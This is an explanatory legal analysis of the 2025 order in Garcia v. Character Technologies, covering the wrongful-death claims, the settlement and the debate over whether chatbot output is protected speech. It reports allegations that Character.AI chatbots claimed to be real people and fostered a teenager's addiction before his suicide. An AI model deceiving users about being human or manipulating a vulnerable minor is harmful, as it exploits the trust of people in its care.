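# Judge Anne Conway's ruling on chatbot output and free speech in Garcia v. Character Technologies

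## The lawsuit, the judge and what the order could decide

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was a wrongful-death suit in the federal district court in Orlando, Florida, against the maker of Character.AI, an app on which people chat with AI-generated characters. Megan Garcia brought it in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The defendants asked the court to end the suit at the start, relying mainly on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits government restrictions on speech, including damages that courts award. Judge Anne C. Conway refused most of their request in a 49-page ruling, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), which she signed on May 20, 2025, and which entered the record the next day.

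The order is best known for Judge Conway's statement that the court was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output is speech. She did not rule that the output is not speech, and at this stage of the lawsuit she did not need to. But the statement is easily misread that way. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, written by Garcia's own lawyers, comes close to this misreading when it credits her with concluding that chatbot output lacks the human intent that speech requires.

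### The parties and the allegations

Setzer died by suicide on February 28, 2024. (The order gives the year as 2025 in one place. That is a misprint: Garcia sued in October 2024, and the ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit* also puts the death in February 2024.)

In the complaint that opened the case, Garcia (2024) sued on her own behalf and for her son's estate. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project represented her. The defendants were Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was also a defendant until Garcia dropped it at a hearing in April 2025. Setzer's father, Sewell Setzer Jr., later joined as a plaintiff.

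The account that follows is Garcia's, as the order summarises it from her amended complaint. No court ever tested it.

The app offered chatbots called Characters, including fictional people, celebrities and interviewers. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to produce text, generated their replies. Users could pick a ready-made Character or build one by entering a name, description and definition, then share it or keep it private. Garcia alleged that even a user-made Character relied mainly on the company's programming and training data. If she was right, the company could not easily shift responsibility for such a Character to the user who made it.

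She also alleged that the company had built the Characters to pass for human. They stuttered to convey nervousness, an ellipsis appeared beside their names as if someone were typing, and many insisted they were real people when asked. The app did not confirm users' ages or let them screen out indecent content. Until August 2024, it was rated suitable for children aged twelve and over. The app was free, but Setzer eventually bought the premium version, which cost $9.99 a month.

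He began using the app in April 2023. According to Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months, withdrew from his family and did worse at school. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. His parents did not know what the app was really like either, which helped Garcia on one claim and hurt her on another. Garcia (2025), in testimony to the US Senate that September, said the company had designed its chatbots to seem human, gain children's trust and keep them engaged.

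Google is part of the suit because of its history with Character.AI's founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, who were Google engineers and worked on LaMDA, an LLM for open-ended conversation. Garcia alleged that they wanted to release LaMDA to the public in 2021 and that Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had raised the concern that people would read too much meaning into text that nobody was accountable for. The two men started work on their own company while still at Google and left in November 2021. Garcia also alleged that the model behind Character.AI was first built at Google. She made this claim "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when a party suspects something but cannot yet document it.

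In May 2023 Google began supplying Character Technologies with cloud computing and specialised chips in exchange for a convertible note (a debt that can turn into shares). In August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a licence to its LLM and took both founders back to Google. The deal is undisputed, but Garcia claimed that the founders had set up the company to get around Google's safety rules and shield its brand, then returned to Google and left a shell behind. As of January 2026, Shazeer was co-leading Google's flagship model, Gemini, and De Freitas was a research scientist at Google DeepMind (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*).

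### The judge

Anne Conway had been a federal judge for more than thirty years when the case reached her. President George H. W. Bush nominated her in July 1991 and the Senate confirmed her that November, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Conway, Anne C*. She was chief judge of the Middle District of Florida from 2008 to 2015 and has been a senior judge since August 2015, a form of semi-retirement in which judges can still hear cases. From 2016 to 2023 she also sat on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on government requests for national-security surveillance.

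### What a motion to dismiss tests

A motion to dismiss asks a judge to end a suit before the two sides have contested the evidence. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and asks whether the law would then give the plaintiff a claim. Under two Supreme Court decisions, *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the complaint must contain enough facts to make the claim plausible, meaning that a court could reasonably infer that the defendant is liable. The judge does not assume that legal conclusions, such as "the defendant was negligent", are true.

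A plaintiff who survives the motion therefore has not proved any of her claims, but she can proceed to discovery, where each side can demand documents and testimony from the other, and perhaps to trial.

This affects how to read some of the order's unqualified statements. When Judge Conway wrote that the defendants, by releasing the app, "created a foreseeable risk of harm", she meant that the risk was foreseeable if Garcia's allegations were true. She was not finding the defendants at fault, and they could still have contested every allegation. On the claim that Google had obtained Setzer's personal data, she said explicitly that discovery might show the allegation to be untrue.

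To win on their free-speech defence at this point in the case, the defendants had to persuade the judge that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. She was not persuaded "at this stage", but they could have raised the defence again later with evidence about how the LLM works.

The order also did not bind any other court. Federal courts have three main levels: district courts, which hold trials; regional courts of appeals; and the Supreme Court. Higher courts set precedent for the courts below them, so a decision by the Eleventh Circuit, a court of appeals, binds every district judge in Florida, Georgia and Alabama. A district judge's ruling binds only the parties to the case, and other judges in the same district don't have to follow it. The judge can also revise her ruling until the case reaches final judgment. The Florida Supreme Court has final authority on questions of Florida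 law, such as what counts as a product.

A judge must follow "binding" authority but may choose to follow "persuasive" authority if its reasoning convinces. Judge Conway cited persuasive authority at the most contested point of her order, where she let the case continue despite the free-speech defence. It was a March 2025 ruling from her own district, *W.W. v. Orlando Health*, in which the judge declined to dismiss a case at an early stage because the question had no binding authority and the persuasive authorities were split. Other judges are likewise free to ignore Judge Conway's ruling, but a first ruling on a new question can still carry weight because later judges have little else to consult.

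An appeal could have produced a binding ruling. But a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge denies a motion to dismiss, as the free-speech group FIRE points out on its page about the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Judge Conway later refused to allow an early appeal.

### What happened to each claim

Most of the order concerns ordinary Florida law on injuries and unfair dealing.

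| Claim or objection | Outcome | Judge Conway's ground |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability (harm from a defective product, without proof of carelessness) | Allowed | The app is a product where the claim concerns its design, as opposed to ideas expressed in it |
| Failure to warn | Allowed | Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known its dangers |
| Negligence | Allowed | On the facts alleged, releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control |
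| Negligence per se (breach of a safety statute) | Allowed | Neither side properly argued whether the chats broke a Florida law on sexual displays to under-16s online |
| Deceptive and unfair trade practices | Allowed | Characters insisted they were real people, and Garcia alleged that her son believed it |
| Unjust enrichment | Allowed | The defendants allegedly took fees and personal data; whether Setzer got fair value was a question for later |
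| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed, with no leave to amend | No conduct outrageous enough under Florida law, and none directed at Garcia |
| Founders' objection to the court's jurisdiction | Denied, with leave to refile after 90 days | Garcia could first gather evidence on the founders' control of the company |

The judge denied the motions on all the remaining claims too, including the wrongful-death claim. She also let Garcia proceed against Google, both as the maker of a component and for aiding and abetting Character Technologies.

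Judge Conway allowed the negligence claim under a broad Florida rule that anyone who creates a general and foreseeable risk to others must take precautions against it. She rejected Garcia's separate argument that the defendants had a duty to prevent her son's suicide. In Florida that duty usually depends on physical custody, which Garcia conceded the defendants never had, and she cited no authority for extending the rule to control over an app. The negligence per se claim survived largely by default. Conway noted that both sides had offered only "conclusory statements" on whether the exchanges amounted to simulated sexual activity, and she did not analyze the question further.

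Only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress failed, for two reasons. First, Florida courts typically look for offensive physical contact before they find conduct outrageous enough, and everything here had happened online. Second, even if the conduct was outrageous, it was directed at Setzer, and a parent can recover for such conduct toward a child only if she was present to witness it. Garcia argued that she had not known what was happening, which also supported her claim that the company should have warned her.

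The founders objected that a Florida court had no power over them personally. Garcia conceded that neither Florida's statute on out-of-state defendants nor the Constitution's due-process clause gave the court that power directly. She argued instead that the founders had so dominated and misused the company that the law should treat them and it as one, which is called the "alter ego" theory. Her complaint never used that phrase, but Judge Conway found allegations in it that "conceivably could support" the theory and gave Garcia 90 days to look for evidence. According to Law360's timeline of the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, one founder renewed the objection in August 2025, and Garcia was still opposing it that December.

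### The settlement

On January 7, 2026, the parties told the court that they had settled, and the court dismissed and closed the case. Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the agreement covered Character Technologies, both founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. No trial took place, and no appeals court reviewed the order.

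The filings disclosed no terms. Nolan described a "settlement in principle" and found no admission of liability in the court papers. The company had already announced in October 2025 that it would ban open-ended chats for users under 18.

The Associated Press (2026) reported that judges had yet to approve the settlement agreements. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the parties in Florida had 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the case for good cause. The court extended that deadline on April 10, according to a later ruling in the same case, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2026). That ruling, issued on June 11, struck an Orlando law firm's claim to a share of the legal fees because the firm's own records did not support it. The ruling mentions no final order or judgment ending Garcia's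 suit, and it is unclear whether the parties have since completed the settlement.

On July 31, 2026, the parties in the Colorado suits told the court that they had signed their settlement agreements and were waiting for judges to approve a settlement involving a minor, according to MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026).

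## How the judge reasoned about free speech

Judge Conway's reasoning on the free-speech defence fills pages 24 to 32 of the order. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) calls this analysis "cursory". The case settled before she revisited the defence with evidence.

Character Technologies raised the free speech defence in its January 2025 motion to dismiss the suit, according to *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, a commentary from the think tank AEI. The company argued that the chatbot's output is speech, that users have a First Amendment right to receive speech whatever its source, and that this right barred all of Garcia's claims. Because the argument rested on listeners' rights, the company did not have to name a speaker. Naming one would have been awkward, since none of the people in the case claimed the chatbot's words as their own, as Garcia pointed out in a brief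 summarised in Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*.

Garcia replied that the company could not assert its users' free speech rights, and that the chatbot's output was not speech. Judge Conway rejected the first argument. She left open whether the output was speech, which was enough to let the case proceed.

### Borrowing the users' rights

Ordinarily a party to a lawsuit can assert only its own rights. Courts make an exception when the party has a close relationship with the people whose rights are at stake and something hinders them from protecting their own interests. Courts apply this test loosely when a restriction on a seller would in practice keep customers from getting what the seller offers, and Judge Conway relied on two Supreme Court cases of that type.

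One was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Craig v. Boren* (1976). Oklahoma let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. A young man and a beer seller challenged the law. He turned 21 before the Court decided the case, which left only the seller with a live claim, and the Court let her argue that the law discriminated against her male customers. The law bound sellers, so she would lose sales if she obeyed it and risk her licence if she didn't. Her customers also could not buy beer unless someone was willing to sell it.

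The other case was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Eisenstadt v. Baird* (1972). William Baird gave a young woman contraceptive foam at the end of a lecture at Boston University, and Massachusetts convicted him under a law that kept unmarried people from obtaining contraceptives to prevent pregnancy. The Court let him assert unmarried people's rights, partly because the law punished only distributors, so the people denied contraceptives could not challenge it as defendants.

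Judge Conway found Character Technologies "analogous" to both challengers. The beer seller is the closer match, because Character Technologies simply had customers, whereas the Court in *Eisenstadt* stressed that Baird was an advocate who had given the foam away to challenge the law. Neither case was about speech, but if anything that helps the company, because courts relax the rule further when speech is at stake. The Court noted this in *Eisenstadt*, and Judge Conway cited a 1984 decision for a similar point.

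The company therefore won only permission to make this argument. Judge Conway wrote of the users' "purported" right to receive the output, and she put the word "speech" in quotation marks. *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* (Payne, 2025), an otherwise careful Associated Press report, overstates the ruling by saying she found that users have this right. Judge Conway also did not address Garcia's argument, reported by Law360, that a listener's right depends on a human speaker.

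In footnote 8, at the end of this part, she wrote that the chatbot is not a "person" and that the Bill of Rights therefore does not protect it. She cited the Eleventh Circuit's *Miles v. City Council of Augusta, Georgia* (1983), a case about a talking cat. Carl and Elaine Miles were collecting money from passers-by in Augusta who wanted to hear their cat Blackie talk, and the police made them buy a $50 business licence. They sued, arguing among other things that the licensing ordinance infringed free speech, and lost. In a footnote, the appeals judges declined to hear any claim about the cat's rights. They wrote that Blackie was not a person and that, even if he had rights, his owners had no need to assert them, since "Blackie can clearly speak for himself."

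*Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* (Bomboy, 2025) reports that Garcia's lawyers called *Miles*, the cat case, a "large obstacle" to the defence. They argued that the company's argument fell short without a person as speaker. The company answered that three sentences in a humorous footnote had nothing to do with listeners. Judge Conway's use of the case fits the company's reading. She cited it only to show that the chatbot has no rights, right after she had let the company assert the rights of people who do have them. Footnote 8 does not answer the separate question of whether those people have a right to read what a non-person writes.

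### Why the comparisons fell short

The company now had to show that there was speech for the users to receive. It started from a line in two Eleventh Circuit decisions, "speech is speech", and concluded that the chatbot's output was "pure speech" with comprehensive protection. Those decisions concerned what doctors and therapists may say to their patients, where nobody doubted that a person was speaking. That was in doubt in this case, and Judge Conway wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech."

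Conway found that the defendants had mostly offered comparisons. They likened talking to a Character to talking to a non-player character in a video game (a figure that the software controls) or to another person on social media. She accepted that the First Amendment protects both media, but wrote that the decision depends on "how" Character.AI is similar to them, not on "whether" it is. The defendants had to identify the feature that gives games and social media their protection and show that the chatbot's output has it too.

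In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling or renting violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that games communicate ideas, as books, plays and films do. They do so through literary devices such as characters, dialogue, plot and music, and through the player's interaction with the virtual world. He could be brief because California had conceded that games qualify for First Amendment protection, so *Brown* offers little guidance for a case in which the other side contests that point.

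Character.AI has characters, dialogue and interaction, so the defendants could have argued that it matches most of Scalia's list. Judge Conway did not say why that argument would fail. The list does not cover where the dialogue comes from. People typically write a game character's lines in advance, whereas an LLM composes a Character's lines during the conversation. Her later discussion depends on that difference.

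Social media was the weaker comparison. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms moderate users' posts. The Court sent both cases back because the appeals courts had not examined the laws' full reach. To guide those courts, it also explained that a feed such as Facebook's counts as expression because a company that selects, orders and labels other people's posts is making editorial choices, much as a newspaper does with its opinion page.

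Judge Conway quoted both that principle and its limit. Under the limit, a party that objects to hosting other people's speech has no First Amendment claim unless it is engaged in expression itself. The limit comes from an earlier case in which law schools objected to allowing military recruiters on campus. The Supreme Court held that a school is not speaking when it hosts job interviews.

*Moody* protects the editing a platform does when it compiles users' posts. The company compared its chatbot to conversations between users, which are not editing, and software that composes its own replies is not compiling anyone's posts either. The comparison might still work, but someone would have to explain how.

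The majority in *Moody* wrote that comparisons with old media, "even if imperfect, can be useful". But Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson warned in a separate opinion that it is not enough for an activity to seem "roughly analogous" to a familiar example, and that courts must look at how the activity actually functions. Judge Conway did not cite Jackson, but she was asking the defendants for much the same thing.

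### From expressive conduct to expression

Judge Conway concluded from *Brown*, *Moody* and some older cases that speech is expressive, meaning that it communicates ideas and has a message, even if that message is unclear or open to interpretation.

Garcia had proposed a stricter requirement, taken from the test for expressive conduct, meaning acts such as burning a flag that the First Amendment protects because they convey a message. Under that test, a court asks, among other things, whether the person intended to convey a particular message. In a passage that Bomboy quoted, Garcia's lawyers wrote that LLMs are "machines without sentience or cognition" and have no intentions in the human sense. The company replied that courts need not look for intent when dealing with words.

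Judge Conway agreed with the company that the intent requirement belongs to the expressive-conduct test, and that courts use that test for acts with significant non-speech elements. But she noted that its purpose is to decide whether conduct is similar enough to speech to deserve the same protection. If conduct qualifies by being expressive, she reasoned, it follows that "speech, even pure speech, is expressive."

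This inference mattered because it turned a dispute about words into a dispute about whether the words express anything. The two opinions she cited gave it modest support. In *Holloman v. Harland* (2004), the Eleventh Circuit remarked that it appeared to use the same test for pure speech and expressive conduct, but it was discussing restrictions in schools. The other was a concurring opinion from a different appeals court, and part of it helps the company, because the concurring judge wrote that courts have never required a particularised message for pure speech. Critics can also object that words, unlike conduct, need not be shown to be expressive.

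Conway did not say what makes words expressive. She did not adopt Garcia's intent requirement, so evidence that an LLM has no intentions would not necessarily have settled the matter. She also did not say whose expression would count. It might be the company's or that of the user who wrote a Character's description, or it might be enough that a reader finds meaning in the text. She came closest to an answer when she drew on a concurrence by Justice Amy Coney Barrett.

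### Justice Barrett's question

Barrett joined the majority in *Moody* and wrote separately, in part about algorithms. She gave the example of people at a platform who decide to remove posts promoting a particular political candidate and create an algorithm to find and delete them. In her view, the First Amendment protects the removals even if the algorithm does most of the deleting with no person involved, because it is carrying out a human choice to exclude a message.

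Barrett considered a case in which a platform's owners ask an AI tool simply to remove "hateful" content, and the tool relies on an LLM to decide what is hateful. Perhaps nobody at the company has formed a view about any particular post or about where to draw the line. Barrett asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice in that case. Technology, she wrote, "may attenuate the connection" between a platform's actions and people's right to decide for themselves which ideas to express.

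Judge Conway wrote that Character.AI's output "appears more akin to the latter at this stage of the litigation." She did not explain the comparison, but it is easy to reconstruct. If an employee had scripted a Character's lines, software that delivered them would resemble Barrett's first algorithm. Character Technologies instead built a model that composed each reply to what Setzer typed, so nobody at the company chose the words.

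The comparison is loose because Barrett was writing about removing posts, while a chatbot produces text. A bigger limitation is that Barrett raised a question without answering it. In a passage Judge Conway did not quote, Barrett wrote that the answers in a given case "might cast doubt on—or might vindicate" a company's First Amendment claim, and that the analysis was "bound to be fact intensive". Comparing the chatbot to Barrett's second example therefore makes it a hard case, but does not establish that its output is unprotected.

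How much people shape what a Character writes could have mattered. Besides the company and the user who created the Character, the person chatting may have some influence by adopting a persona, as Setzer did. Judge Conway described the influence of personas as "uncertain" when she summarised the complaint. Evidence of how much influence all these people had could have made the chatbot more or less like Barrett's first example.

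Barrett's concurrence does not bind lower courts, and Judge Conway called it only "instructive". But Barrett was one of the five justices who joined the *Moody* majority in full (Volokh Conspiracy, Reason, 2025), so a future majority on AI may need her vote. The majority also left open some of the issues she explored. In a footnote citing her concurrence, it declined to address feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do online, with no independent content standards.

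### What "at this stage" left undecided

Judge Conway then wrote that the court was "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech, and cited *W.W. v. Orlando Health*, the ruling against dismissing a case "in its infancy". She would have had little reason to cite that ruling if she had already decided that the output is not speech.

TLPC, a technology-law clinic at the University of Colorado that supported Garcia, had asked for this kind of caution. In an amicus brief (a written argument from someone who is not a party), it urged the court not to dismiss a case that raised a new legal question before the two sides had developed a factual record. The clinic also argued that the output is not speech, but Judge Conway did not rule on that question.

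Conway expected to hear more on the free speech question. MLex reported after the order that Character Technologies planned to look for evidence that might change her mind before summary judgment, the stage at which a judge can decide a case on the evidence without a trial.

Even if the company had persuaded Conway at that stage that chatbot output is speech, it would not automatically have won, because the First Amendment does not protect all speech from all liability. In *Brown*, the Supreme Court listed long-standing exceptions, including obscenity, incitement and fighting words. Outside those exceptions, a state can restrict speech for its content if it has a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. That standard is hard to meet, and California failed it in *Brown* even though its law was meant to protect children.

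Judge Conway did not say how any of this would apply to damages for a boy's death. She did not need to, because a court decides how much protection speech deserves only after it finds that something is speech. Garcia could also have argued that some of her claims were about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than the Characters' words.

Judge Conway seems to have doubted that the speech question would decide the whole suit. She refused to allow an immediate appeal in July 2025, reasoning that the case would go forward even if the defendants won a reversal, according to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025). She added that the appeals judges would have to analyse Garcia's factual allegations to review her ruling.

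Several outlets nevertheless reported the ruling as final. The headline of VICE's *After Teen Suicide, Federal Judge Rules AI Chatbots Don't Have Free Speech* is true in a narrow sense, because Conway denied in footnote 8 that a chatbot has rights of its own. But the article never mentions the footnote. It relies on her "not prepared" statement and quotes the words "at this stage", which mark that statement as provisional. TechSpot's *Judge rules AI chatbot in teen suicide case is not protected* incorrectly reports that she ruled free speech protections "cannot apply to a chatbot".

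The legal news service Courthouse News also reported that she had said the company's language models "are not speech", and then quoted her actual words. The qualification "at this stage" is easy to miss because it appears in the heading above her analysis and in the sentence about Barrett's example, but not in her concluding sentence, which Courthouse News quoted.

The news agencies reported the ruling more accurately. Brittain's Reuters report, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide of Son* (2025), kept to what the judge had decided. Payne wrote in the first sentence of the Associated Press report that the judge had rejected the company's argument "at least for now".

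## The dispute over whether chatbot output is speech

Most of the order's critics thought chatbot output is plainly speech. They disagreed about whose right protects it, and the strength of the protection may depend on the answer.

### Are the words enough?

Eric Goldman, a law professor who blogs about internet law, wrote in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that stringing words together is the definition of speech, and that the only question a court could reasonably ask was who the speaker was. FIRE agreed in the brief it offered the court in June 2025. Setzer had allegedly fallen in love with a Character that imitated Daenerys Targaryen from the television series *Game of Thrones*. FIRE argued that the First Amendment would protect interactive fan fiction about Daenerys, or a conversation with an impersonator in costume, and that chatting with the Character is essentially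 the same activity.

AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) reached the same conclusion based on *Brown*, the video-game case. Justice Scalia wrote in that case that interactivity was nothing new, because readers of choose-your-own-adventure books had been deciding the plot since at least 1969.

These comparisons do not address the disputed point, because people wrote the 1969 book and an impersonator is a person. Garcia's side doubted that words count as speech when nobody means anything by them. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) defends that doubt by arguing that when someone hears a tree fall, the tree does not become a speaker and the crash does not become speech. The legal scholar Dan Burk has similarly compared AI output to patterns in clouds. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, replied that developers design and train their models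 to produce text that people understand, which is not true of clouds.

In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, Lyons (2026) called the search for a human speaker a "misguided side quest". Courts protect corporate, anonymous and fictional speech without tracing it to a particular person, and they have protected recipes, instruction manuals and computer code. In Lyons's view, they require only that the expression communicate something. But an anonymous pamphlet still has an author. Lyons's examples show that courts often don't ask who the author is, but not that they would protect words that have no author.

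A year before the order, the law professor Peter Salib made a different case against protection in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He accepted that the output is very like speech, and criticised two other scholars for being sure that it isn't. But he argued that it isn't the speech of anyone who has First Amendment rights. Judge Conway could have reached the same result with that argument, without doubting that the words are speech.

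### Whose speech would it be?

FIRE mainly attributed the speech to the developer, who chooses the training material, gives the model feedback and fine-tunes it. It compared this work to organising a parade. In *Hurley* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Massachusetts could not force the organisers of a Boston parade to include a group they didn't want, because the choice of marchers affects the parade's message.

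Two digital-rights groups, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), developed this argument in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). The brief starts with ELIZA, an early chatbot whose rules Joseph Weizenbaum wrote by hand. ELIZA asked about the rest of the family if a user mentioned "my mother", and about the father if a user mentioned "my father". Weizenbaum could not predict everything ELIZA would write, since it often quoted users back to themselves, but the rules reflected his judgments. Modern developers have less control, but they still tell human raters which answers to prefer and write instructions about topics to avoid or emphasise. The social media company X's chatbot kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions because, according to the brief, programmers had told it to.

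Salib replied that developers of general-purpose models want a system that can write about almost anything and are not trying to convey any particular message. For example, GPT-4 can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, but OpenAI's engineers presumably have nothing to say about them. Training can give a model values or a style, but Salib thinks these are too general to make the model's sentences the developer's own. If a mother teaches her child to be kind and the child says "I love Aunt Jennifer", the mother has not said it and may not feel the same way.

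CDT and EFF have the better argument when a developer decided in advance what the chatbot should write on a topic, as with a canned refusal or X's planted message. They can also point to documents such as OpenAI's published rules, which contain many specific judgments about what its models should and shouldn't write. Salib's argument is stronger when nobody made such a decision, which was probably true of most of Setzer's chats, because the company may have wanted an engaging Daenerys but did not choose her replies.

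Garcia's own complaint made it harder for her to argue that the chatbot's output was not speech. As FIRE pointed out, the complaint described the chatbot's messages as the defendants' words and alleged that the defendants "design, program, train, operate, and control" every Character. She needed that link to hold them responsible. She could answer that a manufacturer is liable for what its product does whether or not the manufacturer meant to say anything, but that answer works only if the app is a product.

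Volokh and colleagues were more cautious about developers than FIRE was. They compared an AI company to a publisher that hires reporters and sets up a newsroom, but conceded that the comparison may cover too much, since almost everything a company does influences its speech somehow. In *A Free Speech Dilemma*, Mwafulirwa (2026) would let courts decide each case on evidence such as how much of the training data people wrote and how far prompts shape the results. Mwafulirwa thinks current chatbots would pass this test. Judge Conway left room for such an inquiry, but the share of human-written training data seems a poor measure of whether anyone is speaking through a given reply.

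FIRE, CDT and EFF also pointed to users, whose prompts guide what a chatbot writes. Salib imagined a woman, Amber, who asks her friend Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo. Betty's haiku mentions cream, which the traditional recipe doesn't contain. The poem and its mistake are Betty's, even though Amber asked for it. If Amber then chants the haiku down the street, it becomes her speech too. Salib likewise accepts that a person who posts a chatbot's slogan is speaking.

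That distinction helps to explain a ruling that FIRE cited against Judge Conway's decision. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a federal court in California blocked a state law against distributing deceptive AI-made content about election candidates. FIRE inferred that the court must have regarded AI output as speech, but the court could have been protecting the people who chose to distribute the content. Setzer wrote his own messages, which were surely speech, but he only read the Character's replies.

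The company might still have argued that the chatbot's output was its own corporate speech. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) includes corporate speech rights among its reasons for protecting AI-generated content. Goldman similarly thought that footnote 8, where Judge Conway wrote that a chatbot is not a "person", attacked a strawman, because Garcia had sued companies, which do have First Amendment rights. Salib answers that a corporation gets those rights from the people who make it up, so if none of them is speaking through the chatbot, the company has no speech of its own to defend.

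### The right to receive it

Volokh and colleagues thought that courts may not need to settle any of this. Their strongest argument was that readers can learn from a text whoever or whatever produced it. Courts sometimes say that dead people have no constitutional rights, but the First Amendment still protects living people's interest in reading Aristotle. They also relied on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Congress had required Americans to ask for "communist political propaganda" from abroad before the post office would deliver it, and the Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it violated the recipients' rights. The Court did not have to decide whether a foreign government had any right to send the material.

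Goldman understood why Character Technologies relied on readers' rights, because calling itself the publisher might have hurt it in a later defamation suit. But he compared the argument to speaking in the passive voice, because it gave listeners a right to content without specifying who created it. He thought this gave up some of the company's best arguments, which concern its own right to publish. He was also uncomfortable celebrating a right to receive content when the listener was allegedly addicted to it and used it to harm himself.

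Salib accepts that readers have a right to AI output but thinks it is weak. His main authority is *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the government had refused a visa to a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak. The Marxist had no First Amendment rights as a foreigner abroad, so the academics relied on their own right to hear him. The Supreme Court recognised their interest but required little more than a legitimate reason from the government. On this view, a government could regulate AI output if it had a genuine and legitimate reason, a far easier test than the one California failed in *Brown*.

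The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that *Kleindienst* reflects the special deference courts give the government on immigration. Salib points to *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), another immigration case, in which the Supreme Court applied a much stricter standard because the foreigner was already in the United States and had speech rights of his own. He also cites *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), a case unrelated to immigration, in which the Court let California refuse journalists face-to-face interviews with particular prisoners.

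*Lamont* is harder for Salib to explain. He reads it as a case about forcing dissidents to identify themselves, but the Court expressly relied on the recipients' First Amendment rights. The right to receive therefore seems stronger than he allows, at least against laws aimed at political ideas. Neither *Lamont* nor *Kleindienst* shows how that right would apply to a claim for damages after a reader's death. In April 2026, Aswad's *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* described scholars as still divided over whether users' rights protect AI output.

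### How much weight can Barrett's concurrence bear?

Goldman called Justice Barrett's concurrence "a slender reed", and FIRE objected that she wrote only for herself, about facts that were not before the Court. Barrett thought that an AI tool for removing hateful posts might differ in an important way from an algorithm that carries out a human decision. FIRE disagreed, arguing that people also teach an LLM how to judge content.

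She was not the only justice with doubts. Littlejohn, in *Chatbots in court*, defended Judge Conway's ruling by quoting Justices Alito, Thomas and Gorsuch, who observed in the same case that even programmers don't really understand why their AI models make particular decisions. They asked whether such decisions are as expressive as human ones. Four of the nine justices had raised the issue, but none settled it.

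AEI's objection is more serious. Barrett asked whether a platform had made an editorial choice, whereas Character Technologies relied on its users' right to receive speech. If readers have a right to the words regardless of who produced them, it shouldn't matter whether someone at the company made an expressive choice. Judge Conway's comparison with Barrett's AI tool is useful only if output needs a human choice behind it to be speech, and she never explained why it would need one.

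Goldman wished that Conway had addressed *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard*, which a federal judge in Illinois had decided a month earlier. The plaintiffs claimed that the gaming platform Roblox had addicted its users, and the judge rejected the claims on First Amendment grounds. FIRE quoted the key passage, in which the judge reasoned that the First Amendment applied because people had developed the algorithms, which generated words and images that "its human creators intended". Garcia denied that anyone intended the chatbot's words in this sense, which limits how much the passage helps Character Technologies.

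### What would follow if the output is unprotected?

FIRE warned that the government would gain almost unlimited power over what AI systems may tell people. It said the government could order them to omit the Tuskegee Airmen, Black pilots in the Second World War, from answers about military history, or bar them from criticising officials. CDT and EFF imagined laws that would require chatbots to "teach the controversy" about evolution, or forbid them to write wedding vows for same-sex couples. EFF later added that the government could ban chatbots that criticise the administration.

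FIRE was also worried about private lawsuits. Courts have long refused to hold broadcasters, publishers and musicians liable for the effects of ideas on their audiences. In 1979, for example, a federal court in Florida rejected a claim that a television network should have protected a boy from becoming addicted to violent programmes, which he allegedly went on to imitate. FIRE argued that developers who face such claims would limit their chatbots to bland answers. It also noted that people have sued AI companies for defamation, which requires a false statement, and reasoned that a chatbot's output could not defame anyone if it were not speech.

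Garcia's supporters were more concerned that AI companies would escape responsibility. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, published statements on the day of the ruling. Meetali Jain, one of Garcia's lawyers, said the judge had recognised a grieving mother's right to hold companies accountable for a defective product. Camille Carlton of the Center called the ruling a challenge to a culture of profiting from harmful AI. Neither statement addressed the danger of censorship. The National Affairs Podcast's *AI Chatbots and the Future of Free Speech* (2026), featuring John Ehrett, raised the same concern about responsibility and blamed what it saw as free speech law that had grown too broad.

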